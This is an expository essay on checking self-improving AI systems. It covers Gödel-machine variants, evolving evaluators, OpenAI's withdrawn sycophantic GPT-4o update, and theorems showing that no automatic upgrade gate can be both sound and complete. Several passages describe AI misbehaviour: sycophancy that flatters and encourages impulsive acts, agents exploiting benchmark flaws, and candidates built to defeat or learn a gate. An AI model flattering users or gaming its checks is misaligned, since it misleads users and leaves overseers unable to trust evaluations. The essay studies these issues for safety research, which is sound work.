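The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that agents that score higher on coding benchmarks are also better at improving themselves. This seems reasonable, since self-improvement is a coding task. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption on completed searches. It calculated the correlation, across agents, between the measure the system had used to choose parents and the best score reached by any of an agent's descendants. A correlation of 1 would mean that the measure predicted the best score perfectly, and 0 would mean that the two had no linear relation.

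| Measure used to choose parents | Correlation on 60 SWE-bench tasks | Correlation on Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own score, in the Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.285 | 0.383 |
| Agent's own score, in a similar system called SICA | 0.444 | 0.274 |
| Pooled results of the agent's family, in the Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.778 | 0.626 |

By these figures, an agent's own score accounts for only about 8 to 20 percent of the variation in how good its descendants become. Noise may be part of the reason, since each agent attempted few tasks.

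The Huxley-Gödel Machine pools an agent's results with those of all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 30 of 60 tasks and its two children solve 20 and 22. Agent B solves only 24, but its children solve 32 and 34. A outscores B by 50 percent to 40, but pooling each agent's results with its children's gives A's family 40 percent and B's family 50 percent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would therefore usually develop B's family further.

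To make the comparison fair, Wang and colleagues left out the results most directly tied to the outcome they were predicting. Their measure still uses information about descendants that an agent's own score doesn't contain. A new agent has no descendants yet, so a gate at that stage can use only the agent's own score.

In direct comparisons, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent solved 56.7 percent of the 60 SWE-bench tasks and the Darwin Gödel Machine's solved 53.3 percent, a difference of two tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine also used less than half the computing time. Its advantage comes from searching more effectively for high scores. Wang and colleagues prove that, with perfect knowledge of each agent's prospects, their approach could reproduce the decisions of an original Gödel machine, but they assume that only the final agent's test score matters. If the benchmark measures reasoning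 poorly, the search will be just as good at finding agents that exploit the benchmark's flaws.

### Solving tasks and improving oneself

Outside coding, the assumption is even less plausible. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperagents* that an agent that becomes better at writing poetry doesn't necessarily become better at editing its own code. Their system therefore has a task agent that solves problems and a meta agent that rewrites both the task agent and itself.

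This separation let them measure the two skills independently. They first ran the system on predicting which research papers conferences had accepted and on designing rewards for training robots. Then they moved the parts to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The meta agent had 50 attempts to produce a better grader and was not allowed to change itself.

| Part moved to the new job | Median gain in grading accuracy |
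|---|---|
| Neither | 0 points |
| Task agent only | 10 points |
| Meta agent only | 62 points |
| Both | 63 points |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent, which had learned to record each change it had tried and how well it had worked. The task agents started from zero because they didn't produce answers in the required format, so part of the gain came from fixing that. But all four versions had this problem, so it doesn't explain why the experienced meta agent did so much better.

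These results suggest that developers who want a system that can improve itself should measure that ability directly. For the research assistant, a higher score on technical problems would be weak evidence that it could design a good successor. However, the experiment measures improvement by a score on a fixed task, so someone still has to choose a task whose score is worth raising.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

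In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI meant the update to improve the model's personality and helpfulness rather than its reasoning, but had to decide whether to accept it in much the same way as it would a reasoning upgrade. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how that decision went wrong.

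OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday, April 25. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. On Sunday, the company changed the model's instructions in response, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

Before the launch, OpenAI tested the update on questions covering mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. A small number of users also tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but none of the launch tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the good scores more weight than the testers' vague impression and launched the update.

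One of the changes had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but had together weakened the training signal that limited sycophancy. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company says it focused too much on short-term feedback.

A larger trial might not have helped. If people enjoy agreeable answers, more ratings would only have made OpenAI more certain that they liked the update. OpenAI already had a better standard in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave and explicitly discouraged sycophancy. But such a rule affects a launch decision only if somebody tests whether the model follows it or acts on a tester's doubts.

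OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behavior block a launch "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". The tests will catch sycophancy if it returns, and human judgment may catch faults that nobody has thought to test for. But nobody knows how often an expert's feeling that something is off will be right, so human judgment has no known error rate comparable to the Statistical Gödel Machine's 5 percent.

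### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

Another weakness of fixed tests is that a system can reach the top score or learn to exploit the test. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) address this by letting the evaluator improve along with the agent. "Red Queen" refers to the hypothesis in biology that species must keep evolving because their competitors do.

One experiment has AI agents that write research papers and AI reviewers that accept or reject them. The search runs in epochs. During each epoch, one fixed reviewer judges every writer, so all the writers face the same standard. The search also produces new reviewers and tests them on an anchor, a fixed set of papers that people have already accepted or rejected. At the end of the epoch, a new reviewer takes over if it does better on the anchor than the current one. The system then deletes every score that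 depended on the old reviewer, because those scores reflect a standard it no longer uses.

To be cautious, the comparison on the anchor uses a low estimate of each reviewer's accuracy, which rises as evidence accumulates. For example, a reviewer that is right on 80 of 100 papers gets a low estimate of about 73 percent, while one that is right on 9 of 10 gets about 64 percent, so the second would not replace the first despite its better record so far. Iacob and colleagues prove that if every estimate is within η of the reviewer's true score on the anchor, choosing the highest estimate can lower that true score by at most 2η. With estimates accurate to 2 points, a replacement could be at most 4 points worse.

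Evolving the evaluator helped even in coding, where agents already have tests to pass. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the best coder found with an evolving code reviewer passed 82.1 percent of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0 percent for the best coder found with a fixed evaluator. Both scores came from the benchmark's own tests, so they are good evidence that an evolving evaluator can improve a search.

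The evidence is harder to interpret for paper writing, which has no such tests. Iacob and colleagues had four AI reviewers judge papers from each writer.

| Reviewer | Accepted from the fixed-evaluator writer | Accepted from the best Red Queen writer |
|---|---|---|
| Sakana's reviewer | 1% | 5% |
| Reviewer from the Hyperagents project | 12% | 40% |
| Reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search | 64% | 86% |
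| Red Queen reviewer | 10% | 31% |
| Average | 21.8% | 40.5% |

All four reviewers accepted more papers from the Red Queen writer, so the result doesn't depend on one reviewer's preferences. But their acceptance rates for that writer's papers ranged from 5 to 86 percent, so their standards were very different. No humans reviewed the papers, so nobody knows whether human experts would have noticed an improvement.

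In a similar experiment with Olympiad proofs, the ranking depended on which score was used. The best Red Queen prover averaged 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a human-designed system. But it earned full marks on only 48.3 percent of its proofs, compared with 55.0 percent for the human-designed system. The Red Queen prover produced more nearly complete proofs, which raises the average but is little use to someone who needs a correct proof. Both differences are small compared with the statistical uncertainty.

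### What fixes the meaning of "better" when the evaluator changes

In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, the anchor is the main safeguard against a lenient reviewer and a careless writer helping each other succeed. Its answers come from people or from ordinary software tests. In a blog post about the system, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues acknowledge that the anchor also limits the evaluator to what those answers can measure. A reviewer that judged papers better than the original human reviewers would disagree with some of their decisions and lose points on the anchor each time.

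Even in coding, people must choose which anchor to use. The same post describes two benchmarks from 2026 that ranked leading models differently. DeepSWE, which uses new tasks that models can't have memorized, favored GPT-5.5. FrontierCode, which checks both whether code passes tests and whether a project could accept it, favored Claude. Evaluators anchored to different benchmarks could therefore develop in different directions.

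Iacob and colleagues want to overcome the anchor's limits by adding other objectives and keeping the anchor only as a safeguard against drift. They tried this on a known bias, in which a reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human ones. They collected the AI-written papers that a reviewer had accepted before it was replaced, and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted AI and human papers at similar rates and still agreed with 80 percent of the human decisions, although it was less accurate on the anchor than the lenient reviewer.

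That was probably an improvement, since there is little reason to think these AI-written papers deserved a higher acceptance rate. But the researchers made this judgment without evidence from the anchor, which contained no AI-written papers. The new objective rewards a reviewer for rejecting the collected papers whether or not they are good. If AI agents began to write better papers than people, the objective would still train reviewers to reject the AI-written papers.

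## Theorems on what an automatic check of improvements can decide

Every test in the previous section relies on a score that somebody chose. Even if everyone agreed on an exact definition of "better", developers would still need an automatic check that applies it to each proposed upgrade. Moser and colleagues prove that no program can do this correctly for every upgrade, even when the definition is very simple.

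### A candidate that contradicts the gate

Their model treats each AI system as a program and gives program p a true score:

J(p) = 1 if p, given the input 0, eventually stops and outputs 1. Otherwise J(p) = 0.

A candidate q is better than p if J(q) > J(p). A gate V takes the code of both programs as input and must always halt, returning 1 to accept q or 0 to reject it. V is sound if it accepts only better candidates, and complete if it accepts every better candidate.

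Suppose that some gate V is both sound and complete. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so J(p) = 0. Let q be a program that runs V on the pair (p, q) and then does one of two things:

- if V accepts q, q outputs 0;
- if V rejects q, q outputs 1.

To do this, q needs a copy of its own code, and Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists. Since V always finishes, q does too. If V accepts q, then J(q) = 0, so q is no better than p and V is not sound. If V rejects q, then J(q) = 1, so V has rejected an improvement and is not complete. Therefore no gate is both sound and complete.

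The argument also works for more realistic scores, as long as the score depends only on what a program does and one achievable score is higher than another. For example, q could behave like the old research assistant if the gate accepts it and like a much better one if the gate rejects it. The argument does not cover a score that rewards short code, which a gate can easily apply by counting characters.

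Moser and colleagues show that even a weaker requirement is impossible to meet. No search program can always find an improvement when a list of proposals contains one, even if it can read the code that generates the list. Their list contains one candidate followed by endless copies of p. The candidate outputs 0 if the search program picks it and 1 otherwise. If the search program picks the candidate, the candidate is no better than p. If it picks a copy of p or reports that it found nothing, it has missed an improvement.

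### Rice's theorem

These results extend a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951. If some programs have a property of behavior, such as "always stops" or "never outputs 7", and others lack it, then no program can always finish and correctly tell which programs have it. Once the predecessor is fixed, "scores higher than the predecessor" is such a property. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues also prove that no general method can decide whether a change is an improvement.

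Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their result about gates nearly restates Rice's theorem. Their proof adds a specific candidate that defeats a given gate, and Rice's theorem doesn't cover the search version. The candidate is an extreme case of a system that exploits its evaluator.

### Random, secret and self-improving gates

A gate that decides partly at random may be harder for q to predict, but no such gate can give the right verdict at least two thirds of the time for every pair of programs. If one did, an ordinary program could run it on every possible result of its coin flips and choose the more common verdict. For example, if the gate flips three coins and accepts a candidate for six of the eight possible results, the program accepts that candidate. This program would always be right, which the theorem rules out.

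Keeping the gate's code secret makes it harder to find a candidate that defeats the gate, but such a candidate still exists. Secrecy is probably worth having against a particular attacker, but it protects less as the gate is used, because a system that sees which of its proposals pass can learn to predict the gate. A gate that remembers earlier proposals has the same limit, since for each state of its memory some candidate defeats it.

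*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* shows that letting the gate improve along with the system doesn't help. A program that revises itself by computable steps only ever becomes another program, so the theorem applies to the revised gate as well.

### What a proof-based gate misses

A gate can be sound without being complete. For example, it can accept q only if q comes with a proof that J(q) > J(p), as the Gödel machine does with expected utility. If the proof system proves only true statements, such a gate accepts only better candidates.

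However, the gate misses infinitely many real improvements. Let q be a program that outputs 1, and suppose every real improvement had a proof. Someone could then find out whether any program p ever outputs 1 by running p while searching for a proof that q is better than p. If p outputs 1, the run shows it, and if p never does, q is better and the search eventually finds the proof. By Rice's theorem, no method can always answer this question correctly, so some improvements have no proof. There must be infinitely many of these, because developers could otherwise add them to the gate as a list and it would miss none, which the same argument rules out.

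In this example, the missing proofs are all about the predecessor. Developers who already know that p scores 0 can prove that a successor is better by running it until it outputs 1, so the result is less worrying for them than "infinitely many" suggests, at least for a score this simple.

There may be no proof that a successor will never do something, even if it never does. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, studies programs that must never perform a forbidden action. Anyone can prove a violation by running the program until it happens, but no finite run proves that it never will. For any sound checker, Pérez-Acle constructs a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden action only if it finds one. A sound checker can't accept such a certificate, so the program never performs the action, and the checker can never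 approve it even though it is safe.

This program is longer than the checker by at most a fixed amount, however long the checker is. In a test with four checkers of 64 to 409 characters, each program was about 940 characters longer than its checker. So the programs that a checker misses needn't be very long.

They seem to be rare among programs that nobody designed to cause trouble. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which about 1.6 percent were unsafe. Among the programs whose safety could be settled, running each for 128 steps caught every unsafe one. Random programs are a poor model of upgrades written by a capable AI system, but the result suggests that these theorems matter most when something is trying to defeat the gate.

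### Checks with a time limit

Real tests have time limits, and a perfect gate is possible for a score that includes one. Moser and colleagues define J_T(p) as 1 if p outputs 1 within T steps, and 0 otherwise. A search program can then run the predecessor and each of a fixed number of proposals for T steps and return the first proposal that scores higher than the predecessor. Generating each proposal also needs a time limit, or the search might never finish. This search is sound, and it finds an improvement whenever the proposals contain one.

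The contradictory candidate no longer works. It would have to run the search program inside itself, but the search program takes more than T steps because it runs every proposal for up to T steps. The candidate therefore runs out of time and scores 0.

Pérez-Acle proves that a check that is right about every program must, in the worst case, take about as long as the time limit. A program could run any faster check and still have time to do the opposite of what the check predicts, so a faster check must sometimes make mistakes or give no answer. In a demonstration with eight checkers and limits from 8 to 1,024 steps, only the checker that ran programs for the full limit was right about the program written to defeat it. One that ran them for half the limit was wrong every time.

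The method also works for systems that interact with their surroundings, if there are finitely many possible observations and the developers know the exact probability of each. The gate then calculates the expected score over every possible history. With ten possible observations at each of 20 steps, there can be 10^20 histories, so calculating the score may take far too long even though it is possible in principle.

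### A rising test score and a falling true score

A gate that is perfect for the time-limited score can still accept upgrades that make the system worse. Moser and colleagues show this with a chain of upgrades, p₀ to p_k, and 2k tasks. The true score is the number of tasks a system eventually gets right, and the time-limited score counts only those it gets right within T steps. Version pᵢ gets i tasks right within T steps, gets i tasks wrong, and gets the other 2k − 2i right but takes more than T steps on each.

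With k = 3, there are six tasks:

| Version | Right within the limit | Right but too slow | Wrong | Time-limited score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| p₁ | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| p₂ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| p₃ | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each upgrade makes one slow task fast and breaks another. The broken task already counted as a failure, so the gate records one more success and accepts the upgrade. After three upgrades, the time-limited score has risen from 0 to 3 and the true score has fallen from 6 to 3. In general, k upgrades raise the time-limited score from 0 to k and lower the true score from 2k to k.

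No program in the chain runs the gate or tries to deceive it. The gate works perfectly, but the developers have given it a property that is wrong for some users' needs. A user who can't wait longer than T steps gets no answers from p₀ and three from p₃, so the upgrades are improvements for that user. But a benchmark with a ten-minute limit could do the kind of damage shown in the table to a research assistant that works on problems that take days.

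Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally testing the system with a much longer limit. In this example, any limit long enough for the slow tasks would show the loss at once. They leave open how fast the true score can fall if the system that proposes upgrades adapts to the schedule of longer tests.

### Restricting the updates

The impossibility theorems concern gates that must handle every possible program. They don't show that self-improvement is impossible, or that no gate works for a narrower class of upgrades. Moser and colleagues suggest studying several restricted cases, including updates written in a language simple enough for a gate to calculate their effect, proposals made without knowledge of the gate, and gates with more computing power than the proposing system. Nobody has yet worked out which restrictions restore which guarantees.

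In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) propose building an AI system from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned, and requiring that the system always stop. Its alignment then follows from how it was built, so developers don't have to test for alignment in an arbitrary finished program.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that checking one finite system doesn't guarantee anything about what it turns itself into. The paper applies Rice's theorem to self-modification to prove that no algorithm can always tell whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after its next change. It concludes that a safety certification can last only if the system's behavior has stopped changing.

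That conclusion goes too far if it means that no changing system can keep a guarantee. The theorem rules out a single method that works for all systems, but developers need one only for their own system. Milawa's developers, for example, proved that each new proof checker was as trustworthy as the first. Gumbau Mezquita could fairly answer that a proof checker is a narrow system. It is still unclear how much a general research assistant could improve using only changes that come with such proofs.

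### Small changes to a system known to be safe

One restriction is to accept only small changes. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* compares a proof-based gate that has this restriction with classifiers, which use a change's features to predict whether it is safe.

Safe and unsafe changes often look alike, so a classifier that accepts few unsafe changes must also reject many safe ones. Suppose it scores each change, and the scores for safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves whose centers are one standard deviation apart. To accept only one in a million unsafe changes on average, the threshold must be about 4.75 standard deviations above the center for unsafe changes, which is 3.75 above the center for safe ones. Only about 87 in a million safe changes would pass. The paper's figure for the proof-based gate is about 500,000 in a million safe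 changes, with no unsafe changes accepted.

The proof-based gate starts from a system already known to be safe with some margin m. Its developers also need a number L that limits how much the system's behavior can shift for each unit of change in its weights. The gate accepts new weights θ if

distance between θ and θ₀ < m ÷ L

where θ₀ is the original set of weights. A change this small can shift the behavior by less than m, so it can't use up the margin. The accepted weights form a ball around θ₀.

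The companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026), tested this on a network with 240 weights that steers a simulated robot past three obstacles. The safe version always stayed at least 0.326 units from every obstacle, and L was estimated at 44.57, so the ball had a radius of 0.0073. The gate accepted all 500 changes with no errors. All 18 classifiers failed. One accepted 37 percent of unsafe changes and only 42 percent of safe ones, and another began rejecting everything after 42 steps.

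This comparison makes the proof-based gate look better than it is. The standard random changes had a typical length of about 0.15, some 20 times the radius of the ball, so the gate would have rejected nearly all of them. It accepted all 500 changes in this comparison because they were about 30 times smaller than the standard ones. At that size, a gate that accepted everything would have had the same perfect record. The proof is still useful because developers can use it to determine in advance which changes are small enough, and checking a distance took 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 410 milliseconds for simulating the robot.

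Staying inside the ball allows little improvement. The best changes Scrivens found inside one ball raised the robot's performance by about 3 percent. To go further, developers must check the new system's safety again and draw another ball around it. The balls also shrink as networks grow. With provable values of L, the radius fell from 0.009 for a network with 84 weights to 0.00003 for one with 17,408. In another test, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters moved through 42 balls without a detected violation, but that test relied on estimates of L instead of provable values.

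All of this requires a stated safety property. For the robot, the property was avoiding the obstacles on 100 chosen routes. GPT-2, a small language model, counted as "safe" if its perplexity stayed below twice its value after training. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so the model could become much worse at this and still count as safe. In the test on the larger model, a stricter set of 50 prompts revealed 20 violations that a simpler check had missed. Scrivens says the experiment doesn't show that the safety check was adequate.

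The gate also gives no evidence that a change is an improvement. If it accepts one change to the weights, it also accepts the opposite change, because both are the same distance from the center. When a small change makes the system reason slightly better, its opposite will usually make it reason slightly worse. The proof applies to both, so developers need another way to choose between them.

### Human judgment and trusted systems

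Moser and colleagues note that their theorems don't apply to a gate that consults people, because a person is not a program that always returns a verdict. The theorems therefore don't rule out human oversight, but this is not evidence that people would judge upgrades well.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2026), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, describe cases in which people can do better than an automatic system. They use three strict definitions:

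- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may answer "don't know".
- It is trusted if people assume that it is accurate.
- It is human-level if, whenever a person can solve a problem and prove the solution correct, the system has some chance of solving it too.

They prove that no system can be all three. In the simplest version, A is a system that always finishes and judges whether programs stop. Suppose a program runs A on the program's own code, then runs forever if A answers "stops" and stops at once if A gives any other answer. An accurate A can't answer "stops", because that answer would be false, so the program stops. Anyone who trusts A can prove this in a few lines, but A has to answer "don't know", even if it could write out the same proof.

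The same reasoning applies to a sound gate and the candidate q from the start of this section. Developers who trust the gate can work out that it must reject q and that q is therefore an improvement, so they could install q by hand. If they retrain the gate to recognize q, the new gate will have its own contradictory candidate.

Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to other properties of a program's behavior, including whether it ever enters a harmful state. They also cover systems that give probabilities. If such a system always finishes and its probabilities are always within 0.25 of the truth, it must decline to answer for some program that provably stops at least 99 percent of the time.

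A system fails the "human-level" standard here if it misses even one problem, so it could fail and still be far better than any person at judging upgrades. Panigrahy and Sharan say that such a system might solve a vast number of interesting problems. They distinguish their result, which concerns only systems that people assume to be accurate, from the argument by the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose that human minds can do mathematics that no machine can.

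The human advantage depends entirely on the assumption that the gate is sound. If the gate is unsound and accepts q, q outputs 0, and developers who "proved" that it was an improvement are wrong. They can rely on such a proof only if they have good reason to believe that the gate never makes a mistake.

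## Theoretical arguments on whether the unspecified part grows with capability

The theorems on gates apply to weak and strong systems alike, so they don't show whether verification gets harder as AI systems become more capable. Arguments based on the complexity of good predictors, the addition of new axioms and changes of concept suggest that it does. How far they support this conclusion depends on what it means for the unspecified part to grow.

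### Number, share and safety

Suppose developers could list a research assistant's abilities and mark the ones that nobody can formally specify. An upgrade might change the list like this:

| | Predecessor | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| All abilities | 100 | 300 |
| Unspecified | 40 (40%) | 90 (30%) |
| Abilities that could cause serious harm | 10 | 15 |
| Unspecified among those | 2 (20%) | 6 (40%) |

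The number of unspecified abilities has more than doubled, while their share of all abilities has fallen and their share of dangerous abilities has doubled. An argument that one of these measures grows therefore doesn't show that the others do.

Growth in the number of unspecified abilities is the easiest kind to show and the least informative about risk, because a single new one counts as growth even if a thousand specified abilities arrive with it. The unspecified share of all abilities depends on how people count. Arithmetic could be one ability, or four, or infinitely many (adding two-digit numbers, adding three-digit numbers and so on), and counting it the last way would bring the unspecified share close to zero. Developers most need to know the unspecified share of what matters for safety, which requires estimating how much harm each ability could do.

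### Legg's theorem on powerful predictors

Legg (2006) argues in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that mathematics can't fully analyze very powerful prediction programs. These programs read the beginning of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next symbol. A program learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it. Legg gives the programs unlimited time, memory and data.

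Even a simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. One that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that ends in 0s forever, however complicated its beginning. But every predictor p fails on some sequence that a program can produce. The program runs p at each step and outputs the opposite of p's guess:

x₁ = 1 − p(nothing), x₂ = 1 − p(x₁), x₃ = 1 − p(x₁x₂), and so on

This program needs only p's code and a few more instructions, so the Kolmogorov complexity of the sequence is at most K(p) + c, where c is a constant. Now suppose p learns every sequence of complexity up to n. It doesn't learn this one, so this one must have complexity above n. Therefore n < K(p) + c, or

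K(p) > n − c

A predictor that can learn everything up to complexity n must itself have complexity of about n or more.

Legg also proves that such predictors exist. Let h be the number of programs up to n bits long that go on producing symbols forever. A predictor with h built into it can run all programs up to that length in parallel. After seeing k symbols, it waits until h programs have each produced k + 1 symbols, then predicts the next symbol from one that matches the sequence so far. For large enough k, only the h endless programs get that far, and only those that generate the sequence still match it, so the predictions are correct. Storing h takes about n bits, so the predictor is only slightly more complex than it has to be. But no general method can calculate h, so the proof doesn't provide a way to build the predictor.

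The unprovability result follows from the bound on complexity. Suppose a formal system, such as the usual axioms of set theory, proves only true statements about predictors. A program could go through every possible proof in order until it finds one showing that some predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to a million bits, and then print that predictor. This program is short, because it contains only the axioms, some instructions and the number one million, which fits in 20 bits. If the search succeeded, the program would be a short description of the predictor. But any predictor that learns all those sequences has a complexity of about a million bits or more. So the search never succeeds, and the formal system can't prove that any predictor learns them all.

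The same holds for every n above some limit, which Legg puts at around 1,000 for reasonable formal systems. New axioms can raise the limit, but only by roughly their own length. Legg concludes that work on very general predictors must eventually become mainly experimental. The result also applies to systems that learn from rewards, because they have to predict which actions will earn rewards.

The theorem limits what can be proved. The property "learns every sequence of complexity up to n" is itself exact, so the theorem gives no reason to think that the unspecified part grows with capability. The property is also a weak standard, like the criterion for logical inductors, because it concerns only the long run.

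### Sequences that take too long to compute

One of Legg's lemmas makes the theorem less worrying in practice. It shows that a single short predictor can learn every sequence that some program produces quickly enough, meaning that from some point on the program reaches the nth symbol in fewer than 2^n steps. After seeing n symbols, the predictor runs every program up to n bits long for 2^(n+1) steps each. It then predicts the next symbol using the first program, in a fixed order, whose output matches the symbols seen so far. Eventually it rules out all the wrong programs that come before the right one.

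The proof takes a paragraph, so an ordinary formal system can prove that this predictor works. The predictor can fail only on sequences that every program produces too slowly. The limit for the 100th symbol is 2^100 steps, or about 10^30. A computer performing a billion billion steps a second would need roughly 40,000 years to take that many, and the limit doubles with each further symbol. The research assistant's work seems unlikely to depend on such a sequence.

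But nobody could use this predictor. After 100 symbols it would have to run about 2^101 programs for 2^101 steps each. Legg also points out that a similar bound holds for complexity measures that include computing time. Roughly, for any predictor with limited time, there is a sequence it cannot predict that takes only slightly longer to produce than the predictor takes to guess. A real successor will therefore always have blind spots, including some sequences that a slightly faster machine could generate. Legg leaves open whether developers could prove useful claims about predictors with realistic limits, which he describes as a much harder problem.

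### A successor with one more axiom

The argument from axioms starts with a predecessor that reasons from Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Its successor has one more axiom, Con(PA), which states that no proof from PA ends in 0 = 1. The successor can prove everything the predecessor can, and also Con(PA). By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the predecessor can't prove the new axiom if PA is consistent.

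This is less serious than it sounds. Whenever the successor proves a theorem A, it can turn the proof into one of "if PA is consistent, then A" that the predecessor can check using only its own axioms. However many theorems the successor proves, the predecessor has to take only one assumption on trust. People can also judge that assumption from outside. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (Walsh, 2021) describes how the logician Gerhard Gentzen proved arithmetic consistent using elementary methods and one stronger principle of induction.

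A later successor could add another axiom stating that PA together with Con(PA) is consistent, and so on without end. Alan Turing studied this process in the 1930s. Anyone who trusts one set of axioms has a reason to accept the next, so the process looks like a safe way to upgrade. Turing proved that it can reach every true statement of the form "every number has property P", where P is something a computer can check for each number. The claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes has this form, so the process can reach it if it is true. In 1962, the logician Solomon Feferman proved that adding stronger axioms at each step can reach every true statement of arithmetic.

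These theorems don't help anyone discover truths. After infinitely many additions, the next axiom has to refer to the whole infinite list, so someone must choose a formula to describe that list. Turing's proof uses a contrived formula that already encodes the answer. People must already know whether the statement is true to know what the resulting axioms commit them to. Walsh recounts that Turing called the theorem "of no value". *Feferman's completeness theorem* (2024) notes that Feferman's original proof also uses non-standard descriptions of the axioms.

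One repair is to allow only natural descriptions, but nobody has defined "natural". Walsh finds the same gap in the search for new axioms of set theory. The philosopher Penelope Maddy recommends axioms that increase a theory's interpretability strength, roughly the range of other theories it can reproduce. But logicians can construct a sentence S such that adding either S or "not S" increases this strength, and a gate that applied Maddy's rule and accepted both would let in a contradiction.

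The conflict hasn't appeared among the axioms that set theorists propose. Those fall into a single order of strength, and the stronger theories agree with the weaker ones about arithmetic. So mathematicians' sense of which axioms are natural seems to reflect something real, although they can't define it, which means that part of good reasoning remains unspecified even in mathematics. An assistant would need this sense whenever it chose its own axioms, but not to prove theorems from fixed ones.

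### Truth in arithmetic's own language

The predecessor might use one general requirement, that the successor prove only true statements. In 1933, Alfred Tarski showed that the language of arithmetic can't express this requirement for all arithmetic statements.

Logicians give every sentence a code number so that statements about numbers can also serve as statements about sentences. Suppose some formula True(x) held for exactly the code numbers of true sentences. A standard construction produces a sentence L that is equivalent to "True does not hold for the code number of L". If L is true, True doesn't hold for its code number, so L isn't true. If L is false, True does hold for its code number, so L is true. Both cases are contradictions, so no such formula exists.

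The predecessor can still state the requirement for limited classes of sentences. Logicians grade a sentence by how often it switches between "for every number" and "there is a number". For example, "for every number there is a larger prime" switches once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* (2005) explains that arithmetic can define truth for sentences below any fixed level of this complexity. According to *Predicativity through transfinite reflection* (2014), the standard definition for such a class is no more complex than the class itself. The predecessor can therefore pick a limit k and write:

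for every sentence A with at most k switches, if the successor proves A, then A is true

It can write this formula for k = 3 or k = 300, but not a single formula that covers every k. Developers will seldom need one. For example, "The program never performs a forbidden action" has one "for every step" and no switches.

Another solution is to add "true" to the language as a new basic term, with axioms governing it. The richer theory can then state that everything provable from PA is true, and can prove this if the axioms are suitable. But the new language also contains sentences that use "true", and it can't define truth for all of them.

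Unlike Legg's theorem, Tarski's is about specification, because it shows that a particular language can't state a particular property. But it gives little support to the idea that the problem grows with capability, since a successor with a richer language can state what its predecessor couldn't and still has a gap of the same kind in its own language.

### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

Even when the predecessor can state that its successor is trustworthy, it may be unable to prove it. By Löb's theorem, if PA or a stronger formal system proves "if A is provable, then A", it also proves A.

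The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives a short proof. Let B be a sentence equivalent to "if B is provable, then A". If B is provable, the system can prove that B is provable, because checking a proof is a calculation. From B and "B is provable", it can prove A. The system can formalize this reasoning, so it proves "if B is provable, then A is provable". Adding the assumption "if A is provable, then A" gives "if B is provable, then A". This is equivalent to B, so the system has proved B. It can therefore prove that B is provable, and A follows.

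Suppose a predecessor wants to hand its decisions to a faster successor that reasons from the same axioms. It would like to prove, for every action, that if the successor proves the action safe, then the action is safe. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only for actions whose safety follows from its own axioms. It therefore can't approve all the successor's actions in advance and would have to examine each one.

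People often give approvals of this kind. *Vingean reflection* gives the example of the programmers who ran Deep Blue against the chess champion Garry Kasparov. They didn't know which moves it would make, but they knew how it searched for moves, and that gave them good reason to believe it would try to win. Researchers who study tiling agents want to formalize this reasoning. A property of an agent "tiles" if the agent passes it on to each successor.

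Trusting a successor without any reason leads to the opposite problem, according to *Embedded Agency* (2019). An assistant that must eventually calibrate an instrument could leave the job to tomorrow's version of itself, which would reason the same way, so the instrument would never be calibrated. *Embedded Agency* adds that existing results cover only limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for a good-enough outcome.

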